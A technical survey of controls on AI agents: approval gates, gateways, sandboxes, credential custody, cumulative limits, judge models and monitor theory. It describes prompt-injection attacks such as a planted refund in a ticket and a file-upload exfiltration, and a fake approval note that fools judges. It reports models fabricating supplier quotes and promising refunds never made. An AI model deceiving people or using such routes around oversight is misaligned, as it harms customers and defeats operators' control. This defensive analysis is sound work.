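The action leaked in all 215 runs in which a model proposed the triggering combination, as expected, since the workflow never made the action wait for the approval. The informative figure is therefore how often the models proposed the combination. The three tasks were likely to produce it, but on a wider set of ten tasks, GPT-4o proposed it in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

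The leak also doesn't depend on how LangGraph schedules work. With GPT-4o on the same three tasks, the action took effect during the pause in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js. As before, this happened every time the combination appeared.

The result was much milder in ordinary customer-service work. GPT-4o and a Claude model worked through airline and retail episodes from τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench tests used to measure fixed rules. About one in seven of the 431 turns with tool calls contained parallel calls, mostly several lookups at once. In the 71 turns that included a consequential call, neither model combined it with a lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

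So on these tasks the models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. The gap in the frameworks does no harm until a model or developer runs actions in parallel. Acting one step at a time offers some protection, but the frameworks don't enforce it.

How often a model proposes several actions in one turn also depends on the task. On five tasks that each needed two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o proposed both in a single turn in all 500 runs. Tasks with several actions are common in customer service. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes to the records.

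An attacker can also encourage an agent to propose a refund alongside lookups. In another experiment, a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 runs, LangGraph paid the attacker's refund during the approval pause.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and Anthropic has since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would trigger the leak. A newer model might resist the planted refund more often, but it might also propose more parallel calls to save time. The scripted results don't have this problem because they involve no model.

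There is little evidence from real deployments. A search of the frameworks' public bug trackers found thirteen reports from outside users of the same kinds of failure: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated steps and two about cancellation. None of the five reports about parallel approvals describes an action that went ahead while someone was still deciding, though such cases could go unnoticed.

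### Have the frameworks been fixed?

The July tests used LangGraph 1.2.7, and by 20 November LangChain had reached version 1.2.24. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists two relevant additions in version 1.2.20: a separate identifier for each interrupt and an optional strict mode that rejects outdated answers. These make it harder to apply a supervisor's answer to the wrong request, but they don't make a sibling branch wait, and the notes for the November releases list no change that would.

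According to LangChain's current documentation, a paused step still restarts from the beginning. LangGraph also has a graceful shutdown, which predates the July tests. LangChain says it lets the current step finish and then saves the agent's state. This prevents half-finished records, but a payment in the current step still goes out. LangGraph's per-step time limits apply only to asynchronous steps.

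Newer versions of other products leave similar gaps. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the stopping controls of seven frameworks and protocols, based on their documentation and released code. It describes stopping work already under way as mostly cooperative, meaning the tool has to detect the request and stop itself. OpenAI's kit doesn't stop synchronous tools, and a server using the Model Context Protocol may ignore a cancellation. Only killing a process forces it to stop. CrewAI offers a hook that runs before a tool call, but some errors in the hook let the call through. The comparison didn't repeat the July tests, so it can't show whether every failure recurs in the newer versions.

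LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how its ready-made approval component can also ignore a rejection. A developer can supply a condition that decides which calls need approval, and the component checks it again when the agent resumes. Suppose the shop requires approval only outside office hours. The agent proposes a refund at eight in the evening, and a supervisor rejects it at nine the next morning. By then the condition no longer requires approval, so the component ignores the rejection and the refund goes out. LangChain therefore tells developers to use conditions that always give the same result for the same call.

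Approved actions can also run twice. If a supervisor answers several approval requests together and one answer is invalid, the tools for the valid answers may run while their requests still appear as pending. If the supervisor answers those requests again, the tools run again, and a refund, for example, is paid twice. LangChain recommends checking the answers before sending them or sending them one at a time.

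### Serialise, leak or check each action

SoundGate's developer argues that frameworks have only three options. The argument makes two assumptions:

- Several branches of one step can run at once, and each can take effect on its own.
- An approval gate pauses only its own branch, and nobody can deliver a decision until the step returns control.

Suppose one step includes both a refund that needs approval and an email. If nothing makes the email wait for the decision, it can go out during the pause, which is a leak. If the framework's schedule makes it wait, the two actions no longer run in parallel. The remaining option is a check outside the schedule that tracks pending decisions and that every action must pass before it takes effect.

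The logic is sound, but the conclusion follows almost directly from assumptions that an operator can often change. The agent supplied with τ-bench keeps only the first tool call from each turn, so it never runs two actions at once. A gate can also pause the whole turn, as in the Strands Agents framework, which has a hook that pauses an entire batch of tool calls before any of them runs.

The July tests found no framework that serialised, but they used LangGraph's basic interrupt function. LangChain's approval component for LangGraph does serialise by default. It requests approval for all the calls in a turn that need it before any tool runs, so the email would be held too.

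Serialising causes the shop little trouble. If the supervisor takes twenty minutes, the customer's email arrives twenty minutes later. The delay could be a bigger problem for a coding agent with dozens of parallel branches, although only actions with side effects would have to wait.

LangChain nevertheless recommends a different mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in its next major release. In this mode, each call that needs approval waits for its own answer, while the other calls run immediately. The refund would still wait, but the email would go out unless the shop had marked it for approval too. This is sensible for lookups, as long as developers know that a pause holds individual calls and doesn't stop the agent.

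The argument applies only to approval pauses. An agent that runs one action at a time can still repeat a step or send a payment after being cancelled. The check doesn't have to be a separate product, because a framework could build it in, but an operator can add an external check now and use it with several frameworks.

### How SoundGate works

SoundGate runs as a separate program. Before a tool carries out an action, a short piece of code around the tool (22 lines in Python) sends SoundGate a request. The request names the run, gives the action a key such as "refund for order 1234", and states whether the action needs approval. The tool may act only if SoundGate answers "release". SoundGate goes through these checks in order:

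1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released an action with the same run and key, it refuses the new request as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

In the coffee-machine example, the payment branch would send its request at 10:00:01, and SoundGate would hold it until the supervisor rejected it at 10:20. A repeated step could not issue a second voucher, because its request would carry the same key as the first. The worker thread that was preparing a payment during the cancellation would finish, ask for a release and be refused.

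The developer repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, and no action took effect during a pause. Only the 215 runs with the triggering combination tested this, but the mechanism doesn't depend on chance. SoundGate also held every planted refund in the injection experiment. In scripted tests, it blocked each failure the developer had found in the six frameworks. These results apply only to actions that go through SoundGate.

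SoundGate holds only the actions that the operator has marked as needing approval, and the rest of the run continues. For example, an unmarked email goes out while a marked refund waits. If the operator marks both, the supervisor has to decide on each, since rejecting the refund doesn't reject the email. An operator who wants one decision to cover a whole plan has to build that separately.

If a tool generates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate can't recognize a repeat. But if the key contains only the order number, SoundGate will refuse a legitimate second refund on the same order within the same run, such as when a customer returns two items in one conversation and the agent refunds them separately. A key that also identifies the returned item avoids this.

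Like any gateway, SoundGate can't recall a payment it has already released. If SoundGate is unavailable, the tools must fail closed. A held action can wait forever, but an operator can add a timer that rejects it after a set period. Whoever approves or rejects a held action must sign the decision with a secret key, as with Leong's deletion tokens, so an agent without the key can't approve its own refund.

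SoundGate adds a small delay that would hardly matter for a refund. In 20 τ-bench retail episodes with every change approved automatically, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change and at most 3.3. It released all 20 changes, and the episodes took about 37 seconds with or without it. In a separate speed test, saving each decision to disk so that it survives a crash took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. Twenty episodes are too few to detect a small effect on the agent's success rate.

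### What the proofs cover

Formal verification mathematically proves that a design has certain properties in every case. SoundGate's developer verified a model of its decision logic. The model is an abstract description of the states the logic can be in and the moves between them. One tool proved the safety properties for requests that arrive one after another. Another checked every possible order of events for up to four runs with three keys each, which came to about 75 million states. A separate proof covers any number of runs and keys.

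These proofs concern the model. The program that runs could differ from it, so the developer compared the two by testing. Over 12 million random operations, the program and the model always gave the same answer. For two runs with two keys each, the comparison covered every reachable state and every operation. Another tool examined the program with competing threads, trying every order of events in three small cases.

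This work revealed two bugs that earlier tests had missed. In one, a tool could resubmit a held action without the approval requirement and get it released, and a later approval would release it again. The developer fixed both bugs and added tests for them.

The proofs don't cover the programming language's standard library, the network, the disk or the code around each tool. An optional version of SoundGate, which runs on several machines so that it can keep working if one fails, also depends on unverified software to keep the machines in agreement. SoundGate's core is small enough to analyse thoroughly, as Anderson's panel wanted for a reference monitor, but the developer has tested, not proved, the connection between the proofs and a working installation. The same person built the gate and designed the tests, so an independent repetition would strengthen the evidence considerably.

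### What a durable workflow engine fixes

Developers dealt with crashes and repeated steps long before they built AI agents. Many use a durable-execution engine, which records the result of each completed step so that a workflow can continue after a failure. SoundGate's developer tested Temporal, a popular engine of this type, with the same kinds of failure.

When the test forced Temporal to replay a workflow's full history, Temporal reused the recorded result of a completed action instead of repeating the action. But a sibling action still ran while another branch waited for approval, and an action took effect after its time limit had expired.

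Cancellation depended on heartbeats, regular signals that a running step sends to Temporal. A step that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and did nothing further, but the same step completed its action when it sent none. These results aren't evidence of a defect in Temporal, because its documentation describes this behavior and doesn't guarantee that waiting for approval will pause other branches.

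The comparison shows that reliable record-keeping prevents repeated steps, but an approval pause needs a separate mechanism. When the developer added SoundGate to Temporal, SoundGate held the sibling action during the pause, and a rejection stopped that action permanently.

SoundGate's developer recommends an engine such as Temporal for new systems but argues that moving an existing agent to one means rewriting its control flow. That may overstate the work for LangGraph users. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* lets developers run the steps of a LangGraph workflow inside Temporal, which then takes over saving their progress. Developers would still have to make long-running tools send heartbeats and make actions that need approval wait for it.

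### When other agents have used the output

Stopping one agent completely may not be enough if other agents act on what it produced. Suppose the refund agent wrongly notes in an order record that the customer is owed $450. A manager cancels the agent and confirms that all its threads have ended. An hour later, a second agent reads the note and pays the customer.

Zhan and colleagues studied this problem with a set of agents in a smart home. A planning agent gave an assistant a device schedule with one wrong entry. The assistant kept the schedule in memory and used it when people asked it to operate a lamp. A separate agent controlled two other devices without using the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

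If nobody intervened, the assistant sent 13 more wrong commands to the lamp. Blocking the planner's faulty output at that point made no difference, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking every device protected the lamp but also stopped the 10 correct commands from the separate agent.

Zhan and colleagues' system, Airlock, records which agent has read which data. After an alert, it uses these records to trace the faulty data and pause the agents and actions it has reached. In the smart home, Airlock prevented all 13 wrong commands and allowed the 10 correct ones. Stopping the planner's whole team, including the assistant, did equally well in this case. With either approach, the assistant stopped answering people. A more selective setting kept the assistant running and blocked only its access to the lamp, but the assistant then gave about 33 answers that relied on the wrong schedule.

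The records have to arrive quickly for this to work. In a stress test with 63 agents, the records reached Airlock's central program tens of seconds late, and 21 of 22 runs had faulty actions after the alert. A shop with two or three agents would be unlikely to have that problem. After stopping an agent, the shop could also take the simpler precaution of blocking refunds on every order the agent had changed until an employee has checked the notes.

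## Which actions never reach the gateway?

The shop's $500 limit applies only to refunds that go through the gateway. Suppose the shop also gives its agent a tool for running Python code, so the agent can add up a customer's past orders. That code can open files and network connections directly, without sending a message to the gateway, so no gateway policy can affect those actions.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports tests of a gateway with two agent harnesses that came with their own shell, file and web tools. While these tools were enabled, the model carried out the sensitive action with one of them and never called the gateway.

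### Fifteen paths and eight placements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 action paths, the routes by which a model's decision can turn into an effect. One path is a call to a tool server over the web. A call to a tool server on the agent's own machine is a separate path, because it travels between two local programs and never crosses the network. Other paths involve no tool server, such as a command the harness runs or a connection the agent's code opens directly.

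They then considered eight placements for a control, from no control at all to one in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to use files and the network. For each placement, they worked out which paths the control would check. These are five of the eight:

| Placement | Paths it checks | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway alone | 1: calls to tool servers over the web | The full content of those calls, including arguments |
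| Gateway with forced egress and local tools routed through it | 3: calls to tool servers over the web and over two kinds of local connection | The same, for all the calls it receives |
| The harness's own permissions | 5: the same three, plus commands and tools that run inside the harness | Tool name, arguments and the session so far |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | The same 5 | Everything the harness can read, plus the content of web calls |
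| Operating-system kernel | Up to 13 | File paths, network addresses and which process started which, but no tool name or session |

With forced egress, the network blocks every outgoing connection that doesn't go through the gateway. Nothing checks a blocked connection against the policy, so Toyoda and colleagues count it as prevented, not checked. The table also leaves out paths that are checked only in some setups. For example, a control in the harness checks a subagent's actions only if the subagent shares the main agent's tool-calling code or inherits its settings.

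Five paths escape every placement outside the kernel:

- A tool's code, running inside the harness, writes a file or opens a connection.
- The agent's code contacts a helper program on the same machine, such as a local database, which acts on the request or passes it on.
- The agent submits a job to a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A process that the agent started keeps running after the tool call has returned.
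- A tool server sends a request back into the harness, for instance to ask the user for information.

If the shop's agent schedules a nightly script that emails customers, the harness might check the command that creates the schedule, but neither the harness nor the gateway checks the emails the script sends.

The entry about a tool's own code is open to dispute. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example, but Claude Code asks for permission before many edits. Its permission system checks the call that requests the edit, not the file operation that the tool's code then performs. This difference matters only if the code does something other than what the call describes, perhaps because of a bug.

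Adding a plain gateway to the harness's permissions gives the operator more detail to base rules on but, according to the analysis, no additional coverage. This may slightly understate the gateway's coverage, because a plain gateway can check two further paths if the developer sets it up to: calls that one tool makes to another tool server, and protocol messages other than tool calls. The analysis omits both, without explanation, when it combines the gateway with harness permissions.

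None of the eight placements combines harness permissions with forced egress. By the same analysis, that pair would check five paths and block a sixth, direct network connections. For an operator who can't install anything in the kernel, this looks better than adding a plain gateway.

Kernel records cover the most actions but give the least information about what each one means. A record can show that a process connected to the payment company's address, but not that it requested a $750 refund. Kernel records also mix the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs on the same machine. A rule such as "no refunds over $500" therefore has to stay in the gateway, the harness or the refund service, where the amount is readable.

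### What the test runs confirmed

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to compare such predictions with real deployments. It replays a fixed list of 15 actions through an agent harness, with no language model involved, so every control is tested on the same actions. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened. Guardscope compares this record with the control's own log, because a control can't log what it never received. Before each run, guardscope sends an action that the policy must refuse, and continues only if the control refuses it. Otherwise, a control that had not finished starting up would look like one with poor coverage.

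Together, harness permissions and the gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checked all seven tool calls on the list. The other eight actions (direct network connections, file writes, new processes and access to credentials) took effect unchecked. Forced egress blocked the two direct connections, and the kernel sensor confirmed the block.

The kernel control they tested was ActPlane, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed for actions that never appear as tool calls. For example, if an agent writes a script and later runs it, a check on tool calls receives only the command that starts the script. A `git commit` (which records a change to the code) inside the script goes unchecked. ActPlane attaches its rules to events in the kernel, so it can stop the commit wherever it comes from.

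In the guardscope run, ActPlane allowed six actions, denied one and missed eight. It missed one type of network message and all seven tool calls, although a control in the kernel could in principle have covered the tool calls. A kernel control covers only the events for which its developers have written a hook, so the figure of 13 paths is an upper limit on what the product covers.

Harness permissions and the gateway checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Toyoda and colleagues didn't run all three together, but the results suggest that the combination would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

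The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths. The table's entries for the other eleven come from analysis of the designs, and nobody has measured whether the controls behave as predicted. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussion with two language models and have no proof that it is complete.

A checked action can still be wrongly allowed or blocked. In guardscope, a $750 refund counts as checked even if it gets through because of a mistyped limit. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that its toolkit doesn't detect hallucinated content in allowed calls.

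The number of paths is also a poor measure of risk, because some paths are much more common or dangerous than others. If all the shop's tools are web services and its agent can't run code or commands, a plain gateway may check nearly everything the agent does, even though it covers only one path in 15.

### Closing the routes around the gateway

An operator can deal with an unchecked path either by having the gateway check it or by making sure that actions on it can't do much harm.

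Many harnesses start tool servers as local programs and talk to them directly, so a gateway on the network never receives those calls. In Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, routing these calls through the gateway raises the number of checked paths from one to three. The customer has to do this for every local tool, because the gateway's developer can't, and a single forgotten tool leaves a path the gateway doesn't check.

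Kodathala's gateway comes with a program that looks for this mistake by scanning the harness's configuration files. It reports an error if built-in shell, file or web tools are enabled alongside the gateway. Kodathala ranks this check as the weakest of three remedies. The program finds known conflicts in the settings but does nothing about routes the settings don't mention.

The next remedy is default-deny egress. The agent runs on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, and it can't access the host machine's files. This also limits paths that no policy check covers. For example, a background process that outlives its tool call still escapes the policy, but it can't contact the payment company without going through the gateway. However, *Stop Means Stop* (2026), the paper that presents SoundGate, notes that this limit applies only to the network, not to files or memory that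 programs share.

An egress control can have gaps. GitHub uses a firewall to limit its Copilot coding agent's internet access, but the firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't apply to MCP tool servers or to the steps that prepare the agent's environment. GitHub tells customers not to treat the firewall as a comprehensive security solution. Someone who reads only the setting's name, "Enable firewall", might easily assume it covers all of the agent's traffic.

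Kodathala considers credential custody the strongest remedy. Passwords and access keys are kept only on the gateway. The agent refers to a key by name, and the gateway adds the real one after approving the call, so a refund request that bypasses the gateway fails because it lacks the key.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, reports that an audit at one organization found keys scattered through start-up scripts, settings files that any user of the machine could read, and the agents' own working folders. The organization therefore moved the keys into a proxy, a separate program beside each agent that adds the key to outgoing requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy, so the proxy also restricts the destinations, number and size of those requests.

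Some tools need a key on the machine where the agent works. For Git, Anthropic uses the key to set up the repository before the agent starts, so the agent can send and fetch code without handling the key. In an earlier design, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection that got Claude to read its environment was enough to expose them. Anthropic could have given the agent keys with narrower permissions, but decided this relied too much on guesses about what a capable model couldn't do with them.

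Keeping keys away from the agent protects only things that need a key. The agent can still delete a local file without one. A sandbox limits that kind of damage. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent read files but write only inside its workspace, and gives it no network access by default.

The sandbox has to be in place before anything runs. Anthropic received three reports of flaws that made Claude Code act on material from a project folder before the user agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by loading a project's settings only after the user agrees.

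### A check at the wall of the sandbox

A sandbox can also be where the check happens. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent and everything it starts inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Changes from a tool call, a shell command or a script can leave the machine only as file operations or network requests, and a monitor outside the machine decides whether to allow them.

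Kairos can read more than a typical kernel control because its monitor decrypts web requests. If the shop's agent sent a refund from a Python script, the monitor could read the amount in the request, even though the agent had made no tool call. The monitor would still need a rule that recognizes a refund in that form.

The monitor in Kairos can allow an action, refuse it, or hold it while the agent carries on. A held file change goes into a private copy of the folder, and a held request gets a stand-in reply. A judge model later decides whether to allow the held action, using more evidence, including what the agent did next. With GPT-4.1 on the AgentDojo benchmark, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it.

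AgentDojo's tools exist only as simulated objects in memory, so nothing in these tests had to cross a virtual machine's boundary. Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The tests therefore provide good evidence about how Kairos decides, but they don't check whether every action reaches it.

That guarantee holds only if the virtual machine has no other way out, the host computer and the monitor work correctly, and the company providing the model is not helping the attacker. Hempel and colleagues need the last assumption because the agent has to contact its model, and the monitor lets that traffic through.

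### A guarantee for instrumented actions

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes one check for several agents that act in different ways, such as tapping buttons on a phone screen and calling web services. Just before an action takes effect, a hook converts it into a common record of who is acting, on what, with what content and where that content came from, so the same policy can apply to all the agents.

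A shared check can catch harm that no single agent's check would. In one example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts it into a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, but the shared check can use its central record to connect the email with the payroll data.

The guarantee covers only instrumented actions, meaning those that come through a component with such a hook, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude anything that bypasses the hooks. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns a different gate, similarly lists the routes by which an agent can change files, run programs, use the network, edit code or alter its memory, and its guarantee excludes any route that an operator leaves outside the gate.

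A missing hook can also lead to a wrong decision about an action that does reach the check. If an agent looks up a customer's phone number through an instrumented tool, OpenAgentFlow stores the number and can recognize it in a later email. If the agent gets the number another way, the email still reaches the check, but the check has no record of where the number came from, though it may still catch an obvious phone number by its format.

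Chen and colleagues' test results apply to the same limited set of actions. On 1,220 recorded cases based on AgentDojo, OpenAgentFlow stopped 96.6% of unsafe actions and interfered with 2.0% of safe ones. But the test passed each proposed action directly to the check, so no action could bypass it. In 100 live runs on a simulated Android phone, OpenAgentFlow blocked 82.5% of attacks and 3.5% of harmless actions. These scores exclude two of the 100 runs, which left no usable record. Excluding them changes little here, but a control that missed half of an agent's actions could still get an excellent score on the other half.

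### What coverage costs

Enforcement mainly creates work for people and adds little computing time. ActPlane slowed agents' work by 1.9%, and Kairos added one or two milliseconds to each file operation or request.

Each new kind of action needs new code. To add a channel to OpenAgentFlow, a developer has to write a hook that intercepts its actions and a converter that turns them into the common record. Kernel controls need maintenance when the operating system changes. Toyoda and colleagues could load ActPlane on only one of the three kernel versions they tried, so they pinned the test to that version.

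Rules for the kernel also take more work to write. Zheng and colleagues studied the agent instruction files of 64 software projects. Of the rules that a computer could check in principle, 73.6% depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. The kernel can't enforce "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, until somebody specifies the command that runs the tests. ActPlane lets the agent work this out and write the rule, but such rules help only if the agent is cooperating. Limits that must hold against a compromised agent have to be in place before it starts.

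Default-deny egress needs a list of permitted destinations, which grows with the work. GitHub supplies a recommended list of sites from which software projects commonly download components. Organizations and individual projects can add to it, and by default the people who run a project can do so without asking the organization. When the firewall blocks something, Copilot reports the address and the command responsible, which makes it easier to find a missing entry. (A permitted destination can still be a way for data to leave.)

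Strict coverage can also stop an agent from doing its job. When Hempel and colleagues had Kairos refuse everything its policy didn't approve, the agent completed 42.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, about half as many as with the judge model. The attacks they tested succeeded about as often either way.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some had to work with other programs on the user's computer. The virtual machine no longer confines those servers, which now run like any other software the user installs.

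The virtual machine also shut out customers' security software, which normally watches for suspicious activity on employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company could thus gain control over what the agent reaches but become less able to notice when it misbehaves within those limits.

A firm boundary can save people work. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't reach anything important. People quickly stop reading such prompts, so the greater benefit may be that they pay more attention to the ones that remain.

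The shop can avoid many of these drawbacks by giving its agent fewer ways to act. If the agent needs Python only to add up a customer's orders, the shop can replace Python with a tool that returns the total. The shop then has no agent-written code to confine, and calls to the new tool can go through the gateway, as refunds do.

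## What harm passes a gateway that checks every call?

Suppose the shop has closed every route around its gateway, so that no refund, email or command takes effect unchecked. Harm can still get through if a rule permits more than its author meant, or if a permitted service has functions that nobody considered. Calls that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, and a call with acceptable arguments can send a false message.

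### Rules that permit almost anything

A programmer who is tired of approving `python test.py` can tell Claude Code to stop asking about Python. This creates the rule `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any shell command that starts with `python`. Python code can delete files, read passwords and send data over the network, so the rule allows nearly everything the programmer's account can do.

In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. These two percentages seem to refer to all active users, which would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule effectively allowed any command. If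 they refer only to users who wrote a rule, about half did.

Auto mode suspends these broad rules but doesn't change the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A user who returns to manual approval for closer control may therefore find that Python commands run without any check.

A more lasting remedy is to write rules about a command's effects instead of its name. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a monitor that runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records which files and network addresses the command uses. A proxy holds outgoing requests. If the policy permits the effects, the monitor applies the file changes to the real file system and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards both. A Python script that copies a confidential file then falls under the same rule as an ordinary copy command.

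Such a policy can still be too broad. The one in the paper has 24 rules and many exceptions, so it is hard to check by reading. Sistla and colleagues therefore wrote down seven properties it should guarantee, for example that secret data never leaves the local machine. A language model drafted proofs that these properties hold for every possible sequence of permitted actions, and Lean, a proof checker, verified the proofs. They depend on Tether recording each command's effects correctly, so they don't cover a file read that Tether misses.

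### What an allowed destination can do

Claude Cowork restricts the agent's code to a list of approved network addresses. The list has to include Anthropic's own servers, because the product can't work without them. According to Anthropic, an outside party reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The control allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, and it did not check whose account would receive the files.

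Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so a request with another customer's key now fails. The proxy runs inside the user's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

Anthropic concludes that putting an address on such a list gives the agent access to every function available there. If the shop allows its agent to contact the payment company, the agent may also be able to change the account that receives the shop's income. A tighter rule would name the permitted function and account as well as the address. The agent could still misuse a permitted function on the permitted account.

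This kind of harm is also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic notes that when planted text causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. An investigator would need a record of what the agent sent and which account received it.

### Small refunds that add up

After the gateway refuses the $750 refund for the coffee machine, the agent may try smaller amounts. Suppose it splits the refund into three:

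| Proposed refund | At most $500 per call | Already refunded on the order | Total if allowed | At most $500 per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Allow | $0 | $300 | Allow |
| $200 | Allow | $300 | $500 | Allow |
| $250 | Allow | $500 | $750 | Deny |

The per-call limit allows the full $750. The per-order limit stops the last refund because it also counts the earlier ones. It allows a new refund *v* only if *S* + *v* ≤ 500, where *S* is the amount already refunded on the order. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a rule of this form for bank transfers, with a separate total for each recipient and day.

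The refunds this rule blocks depend on which total it tracks. With a daily total, the agent could pay the remaining $250 the next day. A per-order total wouldn't stop the $400 refunds to sixty different customers, which only a cap across all sessions can limit.

Plain caps are also easier to check than more complex rules with memory. Ray proves that a program can always tell whether a policy could ever block anything if its totals only grow and each rule compares one total with a fixed number. No program can do this in every case if the policy has two totals that can also shrink and its rules can test whether they are zero.

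*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a cumulative rule on a calendar agent running on the model Qwen3-30B. The user had agreed to a limited amount of disclosure. Every action passed its own check, but in 22 of 60 runs the agent disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. With a guard that added up the disclosures, it never exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the size of the benefit depends on the model.

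Some harmful sequences have no amounts to add up. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because it labels each file and the report took on the inventory's "sensitive" label when the data was copied. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate files.

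On recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration, Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as its judge, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave auto mode Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

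The comparison favours Tether because the researchers included only runs whose actions it can trace and refined its policy on runs from the same benchmarks. Its labels can also spread too far. A text search across the whole disk opens secret files, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and blocks later actions. This caused 17 of the 74 false positives.

### Harm in the meaning

Suppose the agent emails a customer, "Your $450 refund is on its way," but never requests the refund. The email goes to the right address and contains no confidential data, and the agent has permission to write to customers. A rule that checks these things will let the email through.

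Models have behaved this way in business experiments. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an early one in which the model promised refunds it never processed. In a later simulation by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that competitors had quoted much lower prices. Andon Labs says the model made up those quotes, according to Inc. The model was instructed to maximize its bank balance, which may have encouraged this. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a newer simulation, Opus 5 also made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

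Code can be harmful in the same way. If an agent may edit the shop's refund calculator, the gateway will allow an edit that counts the shipping cost twice. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that no formal monitor can stop such attacks without also blocking useful work. They estimate that a language model must inspect the content in 28.2% of the runs in one of their two benchmarks and 22.1% in the other.

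A judge model can read the email or the code, but judges miss some harmful instructions, and making them stricter blocks more harmless ones. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them harmful, and set each judge's threshold to keep its miss rate below a target. For a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything. For a target of 10%, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. Part of the problem was the small sample. Each threshold was based on about half of the 35 harmful instructions, which is too few for Ray's method to guarantee a 5% miss rate with any judge that lets something through.

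Judges are also easy to mislead. Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. The note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

The shop can avoid some of these judgements by not having the agent write the important statements. Its refund system could send the confirmation, with the amount filled in, after the payment goes through. The agent could still write something misleading in another email, but customers would know that only the automatic message confirms a refund. For code, the shop can wait to use each change until it has passed tests and a person has reviewed it.

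### Which policies can a monitor enforce?

Better engineering can fix some of these failures, but a monitor also has limits that no engineering can remove. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and can intervene only by halting the program before a forbidden step. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. Here σ is a run, or sequence of steps, and P(σ) means that the run complies with the policy.

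1. Each run complies or fails on its own. A set of runs satisfies the policy exactly when P(σ) holds for every run σ in the set.
2. Later steps can't repair a violation. If P fails for a finite run, it fails for every continuation of that run.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If P fails for σ, it already fails for some finite beginning of σ.

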